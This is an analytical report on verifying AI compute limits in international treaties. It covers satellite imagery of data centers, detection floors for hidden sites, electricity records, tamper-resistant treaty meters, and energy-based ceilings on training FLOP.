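Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appears to show water vapor condensing above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving because a satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment. They also checked whether construction had finished. In March 2026 one of the South buildings had new cooling towers but no visible vapor, and a crane was still over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as operating at full capacity. By May the fans were moving and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI added the building to the total.

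These signs suggest that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. A local government announcement indicated that the fourth was structurally complete in September. Epoch AI allows three months for installing servers, so it expects that building to open in late December.

Epoch AI's estimate of 170 MW of IT power for the three running buildings relies partly on reported rack use, which images can't show. Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area. Without that correction, the estimate would be about 224 MW. The correction could be wrong for Huawei's buildings, which may be fuller or emptier than others in the area.

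Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from estimates of which chips Huawei was selling at different times, assuming that it installed them four months later. This gave a mix of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs for the first building, and only 910Cs for the others. They estimate that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are operating. A 910C provides about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the estimated 81,000 H100e.

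The 90% interval for that result is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, almost a fourfold range. One of the treaty proposals would cap hardware speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. Measured at 8 bits, Horinger's speed would be between 0.7 × 10²⁰ and 2.8 × 10²⁰, so the interval includes the cap. The central estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁰ is well above the cap, which might justify a request for an inspection but probably not an accusation.

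Cottier and Bye compared their estimate with Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11% of them. The comparison shows that Huawei could have supplied the chips, but not that it sent them there. The images would look the same if Huawei had filled the buildings with a different chip that drew the same power. An analyst also couldn't use the Horinger estimate to check Huawei's output, because its assumptions about chip types depend on estimates of that output.

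### One power reading, several computing speeds

The number of H100e per megawatt differs widely between sites. These are Epoch AI's estimates from the fall of 2026:

| Site | Main chip designer | IT power | Computing speed | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | about 480 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | about 790 |
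| Google Omaha | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | about 840 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | about 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | about 1,240 |

If analysts measured 170 MW at a site and knew nothing about its chips, they could reasonably estimate 81,000 H100e using Horinger's ratio of H100e per megawatt, 143,000 using Omaha's or 210,000 using Abilene's. The highest estimate is 2.6 times the lowest, so not knowing the chip can cause a larger error than the typical error in measuring power.

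The age of the chips explains part of the difference. Omaha's first building has about 510 H100e per megawatt, only slightly more than Horinger, and newer chips raised the site's average. Even so, a site full of H100s, which Nvidia announced in 2022, would have 44% more computing speed than Horinger on the same power. The earlier 65% figure left out the equipment outside the servers.

Epoch AI expects the gap to grow. It projects that in early 2028 Google will open a fourth building in Omaha with about 304,000 H100e on 79 MW, and Huawei will open another in Horinger with about 37,000 H100e on 135 MW. Google's building would have 14 times as much computing speed per megawatt. The chips are not yet installed, so the ratio could turn out quite different. But an analyst who assumed the wrong designer's chips would make a far larger error than they would be likely to make by miscounting fans.

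These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Cottier and Bye wrote in November 2026 that Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, had about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. By the end of that month, Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 was 1,475,000 H100e, about 18 times Horinger's capacity.

### How often to look, and whether heat would help

The time between images limits how precisely analysts can date a change. Epoch AI recorded one of the Horinger buildings as unfinished on May 12, 2026, and in its next record, on August 18, the building was running. It could have started at any time in those 98 days. The building added the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization and 16-bit speed could do 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. This is more than some proposed treaties would allow for a single training run.

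A government could reduce this uncertainty by taking images more often. Satellites pass often enough for buyers to get recent images of most places, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but clouds and smoke can block the view, especially in rainy regions. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A state enforcing a treaty could easily afford this, though it is a serious expense for a research group watching many sites.

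Frequent images are most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists followed a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that the builders had not yet finished the foundations, and the steel frame appeared to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but outsiders had reason to question the announcement. Images may also show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install, but only before the roof goes on.

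Images reveal much less once a site is finished. They show its capacity, but Epoch AI finds that average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For Horinger, that would be 102 to 136 MW. A colored ghost in an image shows that a fan is turning, but analysts can't tell how fast.

Thermal images, which record heat instead of visible light, might help. The Federation of American Scientists suggests future research on detecting heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but has not tested the idea. It points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 with pixels as small as 3.5 meters. At that resolution, one of Omaha's large fans would span less than two pixels, so a thermal image might show which groups of cooling units were warm but little about each unit. Evaporative towers would be especially difficult to assess, because much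 of their heat leaves in water vapor and does not warm the surfaces the satellite measures.

Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out whether a site is operating. A verifier outside a rival state's borders could hardly do this, and a state that allowed foreign drones over its data centers might well allow a power meter too.

### What limits could images check?

| Quantity | What images provide | What else a verifier needs |
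|---|---|---|
| Buildings and outdoor equipment | a direct count | nothing, if the images are sharp enough |
| IT power capacity | an estimate, usually within a factor of 1.4 | the correct type of cooling |
| Power in use | signs that the site is running | a meter or electricity records |
| Number of chips and computing speed | an estimate based on power | the chip type and the share of racks in use |
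| Die area and memory | an estimate based on the number of chips | the chip type and its specifications |
| Training FLOP | at most an upper limit based on computing speed | records of what the chips did |

Images also can't show which chips belong to the same cluster. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not cables connect their chips. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s applies to a connected cluster, so a verifier would also need to know how the owner had wired the buildings together. Images don't show who is using the chips either. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from other firms, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret.

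Satellite images are therefore best suited to checking limits on outdoor equipment, which analysts can count without estimating a site's power or knowing which chips it uses. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permission for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and by October the Federation of American Scientists counted only 12 in a satellite image.

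A treaty could limit cooling units in the same way, but this limit, like a cap on chip numbers, would not stop the owner from installing faster chips. At Omaha, the computing capacity of buildings with the same power capacity rose from 40,000 to 111,000 H100e in a little over two years. To keep up, negotiators would have to lower the limit for each new generation of chips, and they would need to know which generation each side was installing.

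## How small an undeclared data center can be before it goes unseen

Epoch AI's analysts already knew the locations of the data centers in Abilene, Omaha and Horinger when they counted the cooling units there. A verifier looking for undeclared data centers has to search a whole country, and it can conclude that nothing is hidden only if it is confident that it would have recognized a data center in its images.

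### Searching without an address

Public mapping of data centers depends heavily on leads such as company announcements, and a secret government project would produce far fewer of them. Epoch AI also finds some sites by luck, as when its analysts came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even a very large one may look too much like other industrial buildings to be recognized. It describes automated searching as still mostly conceptual, partly for the same reason.

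Small data centers are harder to find because they have less equipment outside, and because many more ordinary buildings have equipment like theirs. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings, and a computer program flags every data center but also wrongly flags 1% of the buildings. Inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to check, which would take almost three years at ten buildings a day.

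Other evidence, such as an ordinary-looking building drawing an unusual amount of electricity, can shorten the list of suspect sites. Baker and colleagues expect images to help most when combined with inspections of those sites. They also suggest asking suppliers of chips and other specialized data center equipment where their products went.

### Cooling equipment at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten analyzed how detection changes as a site shrinks from 100,000 H100e to 100, at first assuming that nobody is trying to hide it. They use a ratio of about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, which is close to the ratio at some real sites. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* gives 88,000 H100e on 82 MW for a data center in Virginia, or about 1,070 per megawatt. Huawei's Horinger campus has less than half as much compute per megawatt.

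| Size | Power | Likely cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | about 100 MW | roughly ten times as much as at 10,000 H100e | very few places |
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
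| 100 H100e | about 0.1 MW | small outdoor condensers | nearly half of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. It gives off about 5 kilowatts of heat per square meter, so its cooling equipment is much larger than a building of that size would normally have. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At that rate, a country with a million of these smaller buildings would have 30,000 with a cooling tower. Analysts would therefore have to judge whether the towers were too large for the building, which is harder than checking whether it had any.

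At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment no longer looks out of place. At 100 H100e, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its condensers look like the air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and airplanes can take sharper pictures, including from the side, but the pictures show only the outside, and the host state can close its airspace to the aircraft. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

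Legitimate data centers are also more numerous at smaller sizes. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers larger than 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 larger than 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, note that the first range is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Most of these data centers were not built for AI, so a verifier that found an unfamiliar one would still have to check what was inside.

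### The evidence for a floor of 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten's detection floor of about 10 MW relies partly on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. They report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

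Four sites are too few to show that the program can't find small data centers. A program that finds half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether the detection floor is 4, 8 or 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites the program recognized. If there were ten, a program that normally missed a quarter of large sites would have about a 6% chance of finding them all. They also don't report how often it mistook other buildings for data centers, which would largely determine whether it could be used to search a whole country.

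They caution that their figure of 10,000 H100e rests on a single analysis. They think it shows that sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes sites above 100,000 H100e as hard to hide and says intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. It rates satellite and aerial images as very useful at 10,000 H100e and somewhat useful at 1,000, and gives no rating at 100 or below. These are judgments rather than test results, and because Koopmanschap and Barten built on this work, their agreement with it adds only a little evidence.

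Cooling equipment is better evidence for a detection floor near 10 MW. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so smaller sites tend to use equipment that looks ordinary. Some larger sites may also escape notice. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, are probably well above 10 MW but have no obvious fans outside.

Concealment would lower the odds of detection at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty but still pose some risk.

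### How much compute public maps cover

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten gave only 15% in July 2026 because they used Epoch AI's estimate from November 2025, when the database had just launched and covered far fewer sites. The low figure therefore mostly reflected how few sites Epoch AI had studied by then, and is weak evidence of how many it could have found.

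For the same reason, the 46% is not a detection rate. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that data centers under 100 MW could add up to significant compute. Many of the missing sites may be easy to see if someone looks. But companies announced many of the sites in the database, so the figure could also overstate how easy it would be to find sites in a country that wanted to hide them.

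Coverage also differs greatly between owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the earlier public dataset it describes covered 43% of Meta's computing capacity, 20% of Microsoft's and none of Apple's. The dataset's coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor, with only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Epoch AI now accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its coverage, but its database is still mostly American, so public maps would give an American government only limited help in checking on China.

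A better test of detection would give analysts only images of a region where the organizers already knew every data center. The share of data centers they found at each size would show how small one can be before analysts start to miss it, and the number of false alarms would show how many sites inspectors would have to rule out. The published coverage figures don't provide this information.

### Which limits could images support?

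Koopmanschap and Barten compared treaty proposals, two of which limit hardware speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and ban anything above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. The draft treaty would instead require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

Dividing each limit by the H100's 16-bit speed gives a number of chips, which the 1,000-per-megawatt rule converts to power:

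| Limit | H100s | Approximate power | Could images alone find violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 16 | 0.02 MW | no |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, license | about 100 | 0.1 MW | no |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, license | about 1,000 | 1 MW | no |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ban | about 10,000 | 10 MW | borderline |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s, ban | about 100,000 | 100 MW | mostly, without concealment |

Only the highest limit, 10²⁰, is clearly above the detection floor. The 10¹⁹ limit is almost exactly at the floor, and would fall below it if the treaty counted 8-bit operations, because about 5,000 H100s could then reach the limit. Even at 10²⁰, finding a site would not prove a violation, because the verifier would still have to estimate the site's computing speed from its cooling equipment and a guess about its chips.

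The draft treaty's limit is about 600 times below the floor. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server, which fills one rack, exceeds the limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the institute wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would never break it by accident, but low enough to stop anyone from networking unmonitored clusters together to train a dangerous model.

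The draft does not rely on satellites to enforce this limit. Under its timetable, governments would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the rest would take up to two years. For the smallest clusters, the draft relies mainly on mandatory reporting, sales records and payments to owners who hand over their chips. These methods depend on the host government's cooperation, so they work much better against private owners than against the government itself.

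Limits on training FLOP can be compared with the floor too. Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 H100s and runs them at 40% utilization. Its speed would be

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

A hidden site of this size would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight years. Images alone could therefore be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP against a single hidden site, since a training run is unlikely to last eight years, but they could not be enough for the lower limits. Ten such sites working together without losing efficiency would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months, which would put even that limit in doubt.

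Newer chips will weaken the protection further. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha data center will grow from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW in September 2026 to 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At the 2028 ratio of H100e to power, a 10 MW site would have about 23,000 H100e and could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about three and a half years instead of eight.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

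Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verifiers should focus on tracking chips from the factory. Their main worry about searching for buildings is distributed training, in which several sites train one model together, as Google had already done with some Gemini models. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site of that size. They are less certain how well distributed training would work over slower connections, but they expect a state breaking a treaty to accept some loss of efficiency.

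The power needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. By some estimates, each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third. If both trends continued, a training run that needs a 10 MW site today would need only about 1 MW in a year and a half. Searches for buildings would then have to find ever smaller sites to remain as useful as they are now.

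Searching for data centers also means checking many that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to non-AI work, a share that has probably fallen since. Some of these sites run classified government networks, and their host states would be reluctant to let inspectors in. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the processors for advanced AI chips.

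The main reply to concerns about small sites is that the largest ones remain easy to spot and may hold most of the chips. Scher and the draft treaty's other drafters expect to secure the majority of chips quickly by starting with the largest clusters. They base this on a curve fitted to public data on AI supercomputers. Those data probably missed small clusters more often than large ones, in which case the curve underestimates how many of the world's chips are in small clusters.

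Tracking new chips also does not find those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if every new chip went to a monitored site, verifiers would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Any chips they missed then could stay hidden indefinitely, although newer chips would gradually make them less important.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, and expect chip tracking to be more reliable between rival states. Satellites make it harder to put many chips in one place, and chip tracking limits how many a state could spread across small sites. But chip tracking requires access to chip factories or their records. If China makes its own chips and refuses that access, other governments will have to rely more on finding data centers, though they can probably find only the large ones.

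## Electricity records and treaty-installed meters as evidence of power draw

Satellite images can show roughly how much power a data center could draw, but not how much it does draw, which is typically 60–80% of its capacity. Electricity records can show actual draw, and they may also help identify data centers in buildings that look ordinary from above. Public filings are the easiest records to get, but they mostly describe plans. Utilities measure actual use but rarely publish readings for individual customers. A meter owned by the verifier would provide the best evidence, but the host would first have to accept it in a treaty.

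| Evidence | Who holds it | How often it changes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | utility or grid operator | when the developer files or revises it | the most power the developer wants |
| Air permit | environmental regulator | when the developer changes the equipment | number, type and size of generators |
| Utility bill | utility and customer | usually monthly | energy used, and often the highest demand |
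| Interval meter | utility and customer | typically every 15 to 60 minutes | how use varies over the day |
| Treaty meter | verifier | as the treaty provides | energy through each metered cable |

### Requests and permits

A developer that wants to connect a large data center to the grid has to ask the utility or grid operator for capacity, often years in advance. *Bypassing the Grid* reports that requests from large customers of all kinds in Texas grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 gigawatts in November 2025. (Its author, Thomas, runs Cleanview, a company that sells data on power projects.) That total is far more than AI companies are likely to use soon. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects all the AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027.

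Utilities base their load forecasts partly on data centers' requests for capacity, so a forecast will be too high if the utility counts every request in full. Some utilities now make requests more costly. AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023, when it expected 30 gigawatts of extra demand. Under the rules that replaced the freeze in 2025, a data center must pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity it requests, even if it uses less. A request made under those rules is much better evidence of real plans than one that costs little.

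Developers that want to burn gas or diesel on site usually need an air permit, and Thomas finds that these permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out. Permits for diesel generators are a poor guide to normal consumption, because the generators are mostly for emergencies. According to Epoch AI, American sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face much stricter permitting, and a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit within hours. But the generators have to power the site during an outage, so their combined capacity roughly indicates how much power the owner expects the site to need.

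### Sites that make their own electricity

A data center with its own power plant may never appear in a utility's customer records. Thomas identified 59 American projects that plan to generate about 90 gigawatts on site, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Developers have announced 92% of the on-site capacity since the start of 2025.

Most of these power plants do not exist yet. By mid-2026, about 2 gigawatts were running, at four sites, and another 1.1 gigawatts were under construction. The rest had not been started; 36% of the planned total had permits, and 60% was only announced or in early planning. Thomas expects roughly 3 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 by the end of 2027, depending largely on permits and construction delays. On-site generation is therefore still a small part of what verifiers would find today, even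 though it is a large part of developers' stated plans.

Analysts can count generators from above. In May 2026, Thomas could see 18 of the 32 gas engines planned for the first phase of a site in New Albany, Ohio. But generating capacity is an unreliable guide to how much power a site uses. Capacity can exceed consumption because developers often install spare generators in case one fails. It can also be much smaller, because many sites also draw power from the grid. Stargate Abilene had 360 megawatts of turbines running in mid-2026, less than half the 824 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI estimated for it in the fall.

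Permits and images can also go out of date quickly. General Electric's energy company says it can install a 35-megawatt turbine, delivered on a trailer, in 14 days. In Ohio, a 2025 law lets developers get approval for on-site power plants in 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. Other developers are switching to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. An analyst who looked only for turbines would miss these, and Oracle and its partner plan up to 2.45 gigawatts of them in New Mexico.

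On-site generation also leaves records if someone collects them. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) requires nearly every power plant to report its output. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) uses these reports to show the effect of cryptocurrency miners moving into five small power plants. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, as did the share used on site instead of sent to the grid. Wasil and colleagues list putting a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. The EIA data suggest that this would work less well if the host government shared honest reports from its power plants, but a government hiding the site would have a strong reason to alter them.

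### Why a steady load is not proof of AI

AI chips are so expensive that their owners try to run them day and night. A data center's electricity use therefore varies little over the day, while most commercial buildings use much more when people are in them. A building that draws a steady 10 megawatts would be easy to pick out in a utility's interval data.

Many of the buildings on the resulting list would have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also draw 10 megawatts or more continuously. A 1-megawatt data center draws about as much power as a cold-storage warehouse, a telephone exchange or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. A 0.1-megawatt data center would be hard to pick out from millions of American businesses.

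Cryptocurrency mines are probably the hardest to rule out, because they too are buildings full of specialized chips that run around the clock. Miners earn new coins by solving puzzles that take enormous amounts of computing. EIA identified 137 mines in the United States by early 2024 and found the maximum power of 101 of them, which came to 10,275 megawatts. That is about 102 megawatts each, the size of a large AI data center. (Koopmanschap and Barten give the same total for all 137, but it leaves out 36 mines whose size EIA did not know.)

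Two of the largest cryptocurrency mines are on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, and each may need up to 500 megawatts. Smelters and mines both run continuously, so the site's electricity records might look much the same for either use.

A site's response to electricity prices can help show whether it is a cryptocurrency mine or an AI data center. Electricity is a mine's main running cost, so miners often shut down when power is expensive. An AI data center has much more to lose by stopping. Thomas puts its revenue at $10–12 million per megawatt per year, or more than $1,100 per megawatt-hour, many times the usual wholesale price of electricity. A load that falls whenever prices jump is therefore more likely to be a mine. But the test isn't conclusive, because some AI companies agree to cut their use for 1–5% of the time in exchange for getting power sooner, according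 to Epoch AI. A secret government site might also keep running regardless of price, as would many factories.

The size of the building also helps identify what is using the power. A modern rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. So a small building with a steady load of 10 megawatts is unlikely to be a paper mill, although it could still be a cryptocurrency mine. At best, electricity records shorten the list of places to inspect.

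### Who can see the readings

Such a search requires readings for individual customers, and even the US government has no complete set for data centers. EIA found the 137 mines through trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' answers to letters from members of Congress, not by searching electricity data. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that private contracts with utilities often keep the larger mines' consumption secret.

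The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) has legal power to demand data from major energy users, but has made little use of it here. It began a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners in early 2024 and then dropped it. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as an option for the government.

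EIA (2026) announced pilot data center surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. Participation was voluntary, and each participant had to describe only one site. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), EIA planned a mandatory national survey after the pilots, which were due to finish by the end of September. A treaty that relied on shared utility records would probably have to require both governments to collect them first.

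Less is public about individual sites in China, though national totals are easy to find. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 1,210 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's running buildings in Horinger have 170 megawatts of IT power, which would be 0.014% of that average, much too little to notice in the national total.

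Economists have compared China's energy use with its official growth figures to look for exaggeration, and Wasil and colleagues cite this as a precedent for energy monitoring. The comparison works for errors in the statistics of a whole economy, but it would miss even a very large secret data center in China. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centers would use about 2.5% of China's electricity, compared with around 90% of Britain's. National statistics could therefore reveal a secret buildout in a small country much sooner than in China.

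The Chinese government has named eight regions as national computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia, and local authorities there announce projects and construction milestones. Provincial governments review the planned energy use of large projects, and some of their decisions are public. These local sources mostly give plans or regional averages, such as the rack-use figure that Epoch AI applied to Horinger.

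China's meter readings are held by state-owned grid companies. Even if China shared them, a foreign government would have limited reason to trust them, because the government that signed the treaty would also control the company supplying the evidence. An American utility is usually a separate company that wants payment for every kilowatt-hour, so it has a reason to measure correctly. China could also learn more from American permits and company filings than the United States could learn from Chinese ones, so public records alone would give the two sides unequal confidence.

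### A meter for a treaty

Treaty-installed meters would avoid this reliance on the host's records, but they could check only declared sites, because inspectors can't install meters at sites they don't know about. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data center, whereas measuring each chip could mean altering thousands of servers.

The meters are best placed on the cables that feed the computing equipment, after the branch to the cooling plant. If the verifier measured only the site's total power, it would have to guess how much went to cooling. With a PUE between 1.08 and 1.4, a total of 100 megawatts could include anywhere from 71 to 93 megawatts of IT power. Further meters should cover every source of electricity, including grid connections, generators and batteries. The verifier could then check that the electricity entering the site matched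 what the computers and cooling used.

Existing meters can measure a site's electricity use accurately, with an error far smaller than the uncertainty about what the chips did with the electricity. Utilities already bill large customers using class 0.2 meters, whose error is at most about 0.2% under normal loads. The transformers that scale down the current for the meter add an error of similar size. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power uses 216 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, so an error of 0.2% would be 0.43 gigawatt-hours.

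The meter needs to be sealed against tampering. The verifier should own it, and tamper-evident packaging and cameras could protect it, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The host will worry that the meter contains a hidden microphone or transmitter. The verifier could address this by bringing extra meters and letting the host choose some at random to take apart. Inspectors would also have to trace the cables at installation and on later visits, because even an accurate meter misses any power that bypasses it.

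Readings from the nearest substation would help reveal such a bypass. Suppose the substation sent the site 240 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, but the meters at the site's entrance recorded only 225. Losses in a short cable could not explain the difference. The missing 15 gigawatt-hours would average about 7 megawatts, enough to run around 5,000 H100s. Gas deliveries could provide a similar check on a site's own generators. In China, the verifier would probably want its own meter at the substation too, since the state owns the grid companies.

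The meter could digitally sign each reading, so that the verifier could detect any change, and keep a copy in case the connection failed. The IAEA has set precedents at nuclear sites, where it uses cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors that work without an inspector present, some of which send it data remotely. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it also installed a device at the Natanz plant that continuously measured how far Iran was enriching uranium.

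The Iran nuclear deal also shows that a host country can cut off remote monitoring. In 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA recordings from the agency's cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of them. The agency could not fully reconstruct what Iran had done during the gap. A treaty on AI should therefore specify what happens when meter readings stop, for example that inspectors may visit within a day or that the site must shut down. Otherwise the host could end monitoring whenever it wanted and blame a technical fault.

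### What the host could fear

A meter can show when a data center is training AI, as well as how much electricity it uses. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter where power enters a data center and found that this pattern can reveal training if the meter takes at least two readings per second. A host might fear that rivals would learn from such readings when its training runs started and ended.

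Slower readings remove most of that risk. In the simulations, averaging the power over one second cut the share of training runs detected from nearly all to about a third. Hourly or daily totals would hide the pattern completely, but they would still show how busy the site was, when it broke down and how quickly the owner added chips, which a rival might value. The host would also want proof that the meters weren't secretly storing faster readings, which is another reason to let the host take some of them apart.

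Reporting less often protects the host further, but it delays any warning. H100s using 100 megawatts of IT power at 40% utilization could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days, so quarterly totals would come far too late for a treaty with that limit. Daily totals seem a reasonable compromise if the treaty uses the meter only to measure energy.

### From energy to a ceiling on FLOP

Every operation takes some energy, so a meter reading limits how much computing the chips could have done. At about 1,400 watts of IT power per H100, the maximum for a site that used 100 megawatts for 90 days is

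(100,000,000 W ÷ 1,400 W) × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 7,776,000 s ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is what about 71,000 H100s would do if they ran at their 16-bit peak without a pause. At a more realistic 40% utilization, they would do 2.2 × 10²⁶. The verifier doesn't need to count the chips for this calculation, but it does need to know their type. These are the ceilings for the same 100 megawatts with other chips, using Epoch AI's estimates of computing speed per megawatt and assuming, as with the H100, that 16-bit speed is half of 8-bit speed:

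| Chips at the site | H100e per MW | Ceiling for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's, as at Horinger | about 480 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| H100s at 1,400 W each | about 710 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| mostly Google's, as at Omaha | about 840 | 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| mostly Nvidia's, as at Abilene | about 1,240 | 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Google's, as projected for Omaha in 2028 | about 3,850 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A verifier that did not know the chip type would have to assume the most efficient chip the host could own, because otherwise the result would not be an upper limit. In 2026 that would mean using 9.5 × 10²⁶ even for a site full of Huawei chips, for which the figure is 2.6 times too high. By 2028 it could be eight times too high. If China designs a new chip and keeps its specifications secret, the verifier may not know which chip is the most efficient.

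The ceilings in the table also depend on the number format, and all of them would double with 8-bit numbers. On Nvidia's older A100, the peak rises from 156 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format called TF32 to 312 trillion at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits.

The energy per operation varies even for a known chip and format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation on an A100, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The chip's rated power of 400 watts and its peak speed imply 1.28 picojoules. A ceiling based on the rated values would therefore be about 14% too low when operations use the least energy, so the 5.5 × 10²⁶ figure for H100s is better treated as a close estimate of the limit than as a guarantee.

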